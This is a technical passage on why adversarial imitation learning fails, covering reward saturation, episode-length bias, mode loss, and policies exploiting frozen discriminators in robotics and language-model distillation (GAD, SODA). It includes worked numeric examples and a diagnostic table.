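NEAR matched the expert's smoothness more closely on four of the six tasks, but its pose error was lower only on running. It did worst with a single clip, which gives too little data to learn the shape of the expert's distribution. Telling two sets of motions apart, as a classifier does, is easier. NEAR's results also varied more between runs on every task except the spin kick, so removing the adversary did not make them more consistent. Switching between noise levels may be part of the cause, since it often made the return drop suddenly.

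### Separating the data by the wrong feature

A discriminator can also classify well while its reward barely reflects quality. Huang, Yin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Contrastive Imitation Learning* that a classifier only has to put expert and learner pairs on opposite sides of a boundary. It may represent two expert pairs as further apart than an expert pair and a learner pair. This matters when a robot narrowly misses the point at which it should act, because the good and bad states look almost the same.

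Their method trains a network to place expert pairs close together and learner pairs far from them. The reward, which always lies between −1 and 1, is the similarity between a learner pair and a randomly chosen expert pair. They report state-of-the-art results on ten simulated control tasks.

Language models provide another example. If all expert text is labelled positive and all policy text negative, a discriminator can succeed by recognising the expert's style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore labels a policy's reasoning trace positive if its answer matches the expert's. It also labels expert traces with deliberately inserted errors negative, so the discriminator cannot rely on style alone. These labels are still imperfect because a trace can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

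### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

A constant reward is harmless only if the policy cannot change the length of an episode. Each extra step raises the return under GAIL's reward, which is always positive, and lowers it under the reward log D, which is always negative. Kostrikov and colleagues identified this bias and showed that it can help in some environments and hurt in others.

Suppose the expert completes a task in ten steps, after which the episode ends, and the discount factor is 0.99. A learner that copies the expert perfectly has D = 1/2 at every step and earns 0.69 × 9.56 = 6.6 under GAIL's reward. A learner that wanders forever with D = 0.1 earns only 0.105 per step, but this adds up to 10.5, so the learner earns more by never finishing the task.

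In a task where the expert stays upright indefinitely, log D causes the opposite problem by favoring a learner that falls early. A perfect copy of the expert, with D = 0.5, earns −0.69 per step, or −69 over 100 steps. A learner that falls over at once, with D = 0.01 on its only step, earns −4.6.

AIRL's reward can be positive or negative. With an optimal discriminator, its average over the learner's own data is minus the KL divergence from the learner's distribution to the expert's, so this average is negative until the two distributions match. The reward can therefore also encourage the learner to end episodes early.

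Kostrikov and colleagues' correction adds an artificial absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. This state appears in both the expert's and the learner's data, so the discriminator learns a reward for it. Ending an episode then has a learned value instead of an automatic value of zero. In the ten-step task, a learner that finishes like the expert keeps earning 0.69 per step in the absorbing state, and its total of 69 easily beats the wanderer's. In the balancing task, the expert never enters the absorbing state, so D there is close to 0. At D = 0.01, a learner that falls over at once loses about 460.

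Orsini and colleagues tested this correction in their large comparison. In five of their ten tasks, episodes ended early if the robot fell or dropped the pen, so longer episodes usually meant better behaviour. GAIL's reward performed much better than the others on these tasks without the absorbing state, but adding the state removed that advantage. A high return on such a benchmark may therefore come largely from the reward's sign.

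Results in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* fit the same explanation. The paper fixed the length of episodes on five simulated robots but let it vary on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. One reward formula, √(ρ_E/ρ_π) − 1, is negative wherever the learner visits a pair more often than the expert does. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, learners trained with this formula scored between 0.82 and 1.49 on the robots, but −0.02 and −0.01 on two of the games. Learners trained with two other formulas that can become negative also scored about zero on both games.

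### Lost modes

A policy can also collapse onto part of the expert's behaviour. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left or right, each with probability 0.499, and goes straight into it with probability 0.002. The learner's steering follows a bell curve, so it cannot go both left and right often without also going straight often. It can go left 98% of the time and take each of the other routes 1% of the time, or it can take all three equally often.

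The choice between these policies depends on how one measures distance from the expert. The reward formula sets this measure, at least if the discriminator is optimal and all episodes have the same length. AIRL's reward corresponds to the KL divergence from learner to expert, which heavily penalises the learner for doing things the expert never does. The KL divergence from expert to learner heavily penalises it for leaving out things the expert does. GAIL's reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

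| Distance from the expert | Mostly left | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| KL, learner to expert (AIRL) | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| Jensen–Shannon (GAIL) | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| KL, expert to learner | 1.61 | 0.39 |

Under AIRL's measure, the learner that loses a mode by abandoning one of the expert's two routes scores better. Under the other two measures, the learner that crashes a third of the time scores better. Losing a mode is clearly preferable here, and the task's true return would not reveal the missing route because the left route works.

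Orsini and colleagues found that GAIL's reward did better than AIRL's on the two tasks with human demonstrations. They suspect that GAIL's bounded penalty helps when the learner cannot match the data exactly. In these tasks, for example, the human demonstrators chose when to stop, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps.

FAIRL, another variant, uses the reward −ℓe^ℓ to minimise the KL divergence from expert to learner, which should in principle protect the expert's modes. But for the learner that mostly goes left, an optimal discriminator gives the right route a score of ℓ = 3.9, so the right route's reward is −195, while the left route's is 0.34. A policy update on these rewards makes the learner avoid the right route even more. The derivation does not account for this, because the formula gives the divergence's value at the current policy, while the policy update treats the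 reward as fixed.

Orsini and colleagues found that FAIRL did much worse than the other reward formulas they compared, especially with off-policy algorithms. They suspect that its exponential term produces extreme rewards, since clipping the rewards helped.

### A reward formula found by automated search

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* searches for a reward formula instead of deriving one from a divergence. The search began with the GAIL, AIRL, FAIRL and log D formulas. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, received two formulas and their scores and wrote a new one as computer code. To score each candidate, the search trained policies on the MinAtar game Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between their behaviour and the expert's. After 200 candidates and about three hours, the best formula was

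r = ½ σ(ℓ)(tanh ℓ + 1)

which simplifies to σ(ℓ)σ(2ℓ). It rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape and equals 0.25 at ℓ = 0. On Space Invaders, it reduced the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL, the best of the starting formulas, and increased the return by 12.5%.

The paper attributes the gain to how the formula treats poor behaviour. Most of the learner's scores lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching −2 from nearly random play. GAIL's reward at ℓ = −2 is 18% of its reward at ℓ = 0, while the new formula's is less than 1%. In the obstacle example, the new formula gives the learner that mostly goes left a reward of 0.98 for going right, 0.07 for going left and 0.006 for going straight. GAIL gives 3.93, 0.41 and 0.18.

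The formula also worked on tasks outside the search. It clearly beat the four starting formulas on two other games. On five simulated robots, it had the highest mean return, though AIRL had a slightly higher median and did better on Reacher. A second search on Space Invaders produced formulas of a similar shape, and the same formula ranked among the five best in a search on Breakout.

The advantage over GAIL depended on how the discriminator was regularised. The table gives average scores on three games, again with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert.

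| Regularisation | Searched formula | GAIL's formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The search used a gradient penalty, which tends to keep the scores moderate. When the discriminator is very confident, the new formula flattens even sooner than GAIL's. At ℓ = −5 its reward is 0.0000003, compared with 0.0067 for GAIL's. This may explain why it does slightly worse without a regulariser. The reward is always positive, so it still favours long episodes when their length can vary. The formula does not correspond to a valid divergence, so there is no theory of what it converges to.

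### Spoiling a good start

A policy can first be trained with supervised learning to copy the demonstrations, which makes it much better than a random one. Orsini and colleagues found that this advantage usually disappeared soon after adversarial training began, and that the final benefit was very small on most tasks. The discriminator and critic were randomly initialised, so the policy was learning from meaningless rewards and value estimates.

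The same problem occurs with language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model to imitate a larger one using only the larger model's text. In Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the paper's method, the small model is the policy. The discriminator is a second copy of the small model that gives each response a single score and learns to score the large model's response above the small model's for the same prompt. The policy then trains on these scores with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average.

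GAD normally begins with a warm-up of one pass through the data, in which the policy learns by supervised copying and the discriminator learns to compare responses. Chi and colleagues removed the warm-up for one player at a time, using a student with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the student's responses against its own reference answers, with 50 meaning equal quality. "Other tests" is the average over three datasets outside the training source.

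| Training | Main test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| No warm-up for the policy | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| Supervised copying only | 49.2 | 48.3 |

With an untrained discriminator, adversarial training did slightly worse than supervised copying alone. An unprepared policy caused a smaller drop in performance, which Chi and colleagues attribute to the discriminator recognising its responses too easily. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter policy with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered the main score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

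### Exploiting a frozen discriminator

If the discriminator stops learning, the policy can keep exploiting its mistakes. In the one-state game, if w stays fixed at 0.5, the learner's best response is to take action 1 every time, even though the expert does so only 70% of the time. Fixing w at 0 gives the learner no signal. A fixed reward therefore cannot train the learner to match an expert that randomizes unless something else, such as an entropy bonus, keeps the learner from choosing a single action.

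Chi and colleagues compared frozen and co-trained discriminators. For the frozen version, they first trained the policy by supervised copying, then froze it while a discriminator trained on its responses for two passes through the data. They then trained the policy with that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the policy was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, compared with the large model's average of 329. The co-trained version did not fail this way in runs of about 2,400 steps, including the warm-up.

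Co-training did not entirely stop responses from getting longer. On the main test, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 345 tokens before training and 414 after GAD. Chi and colleagues also chose their final models from checkpoints whose responses had an acceptable length, so the published scores exclude checkpoints whose responses became too long.

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) question whether the discriminator is needed. They collect the small model's responses once, before any training, and pair each with the large model's response to the same prompt. After a brief warm-up, they train the small model to make the large model's responses more likely relative to its own original ones. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster.

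SODA avoids the exploitation that ruined the frozen discriminator because it trains only on a fixed set of stored comparison pairs. Under GRPO, by contrast, the policy keeps generating new responses and reinforces any that the discriminator overrates. Co-training the discriminator therefore matters most when the policy explores new responses to increase the learned reward.

Chen and colleagues also argue that GAD's reward saturates if its discriminator becomes too strong. However, GAD uses the discriminator's raw score, which does not saturate as GAIL's reward does, and GRPO rescales the differences within each group. The reward would saturate only if the discriminator gave almost the same score to all the policy's responses to a prompt.

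Other work keeps training both players. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model and a discriminator from questions and expert answers alone. The discriminator also reasons before comparing the model's answers with the expert's.

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) let the discriminator keep learning but slow its forgetting. Half of each discriminator training batch comes from a store of comparisons covering roughly the last 16 updates, while the policy still trains only on fresh responses. They prove that the best score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the large model to its probability under the mixture of responses in the discriminator's training data, plus a constant for each prompt. When the discriminator trains only on fresh responses,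 this score is AIRL's reward, which helps explain why Chi and colleagues saw GAD concentrate on a few modes in a toy example.

Suppose the large model gives answer A 80% of the time and the current policy gives it 20% of the time. The best discriminator then scores A 2.77 higher than the alternative. If the stored responses are split evenly between the two answers, the gap falls to 2.01, so a temporary swing in the policy has less effect on the reward.

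In one run of 748 updates, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the large model's response higher. Ordinary GAD averaged 89%, with a minimum of 41% and six dips below 50%. The stored comparisons reduced the dips to one and the standard deviation from 8.7 to 6.8 percentage points. The final models also scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than GAD's on average, depending on the policy and the grading model. A policy can evidently still learn from a discriminator that is right most of the time, so high accuracy alone does not indicate collapse.

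### Telling the mechanisms apart

Neither the discriminator's loss nor its accuracy identifies a mechanism. The table lists measurements that would separate them.

| Suspected problem | Measurement | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturated reward | Spread of scores and rewards over the learner's pairs | Scores vary but rewards barely do |
| Uninformative discriminator | The same | The scores themselves are nearly equal |
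| Episode-length bias | Train with a constant reward of the same sign | The policy reaches a similar return |
| Lost modes | Match each demonstration to the nearest learner episode | Some demonstrations have no close match despite a high return |
| Spoiled pretraining | Hold the policy fixed until the discriminator and critic have trained | The early drop in return disappears |
| Exploited reward | Score recent behaviour with a newly trained discriminator | The old reward rises while the new one falls |
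| Cycling | Score a fixed set of pairs at every checkpoint | Rewards rise and fall repeatedly, with the policy following |

The newly trained discriminator needs a baseline because it may separate almost any learner from the demonstrations, as the retraining by Diwan and colleagues shows. One can test it on held-out demonstrations and compare its accuracy with that of a similar discriminator trained to separate two halves of the expert's data. If the learner is much easier to separate from the demonstrations than the two halves are from each other, the policy has not matched the expert. This test would also detect a case like KlaskTron-IL, where the discriminator's accuracy stayed near chance while the policy became passive.

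The fixed set of pairs matters for detecting cycles because either player may be responsible when a discriminator's accuracy changes on fresh data. Ma and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,024 responses to compare two final discriminators. Scoring such a set throughout training would show how the reward changes, separately from changes in the other player.

Pausing the policy, as Diwan and colleagues did, is another way to check for cycling, because cycling requires both players to respond to each other. In the one-state game, if p stops at any value other than q, the reward moves to its limit and stays there. If the reward keeps fluctuating while the policy is paused, the fluctuations come from the discriminator's own training.
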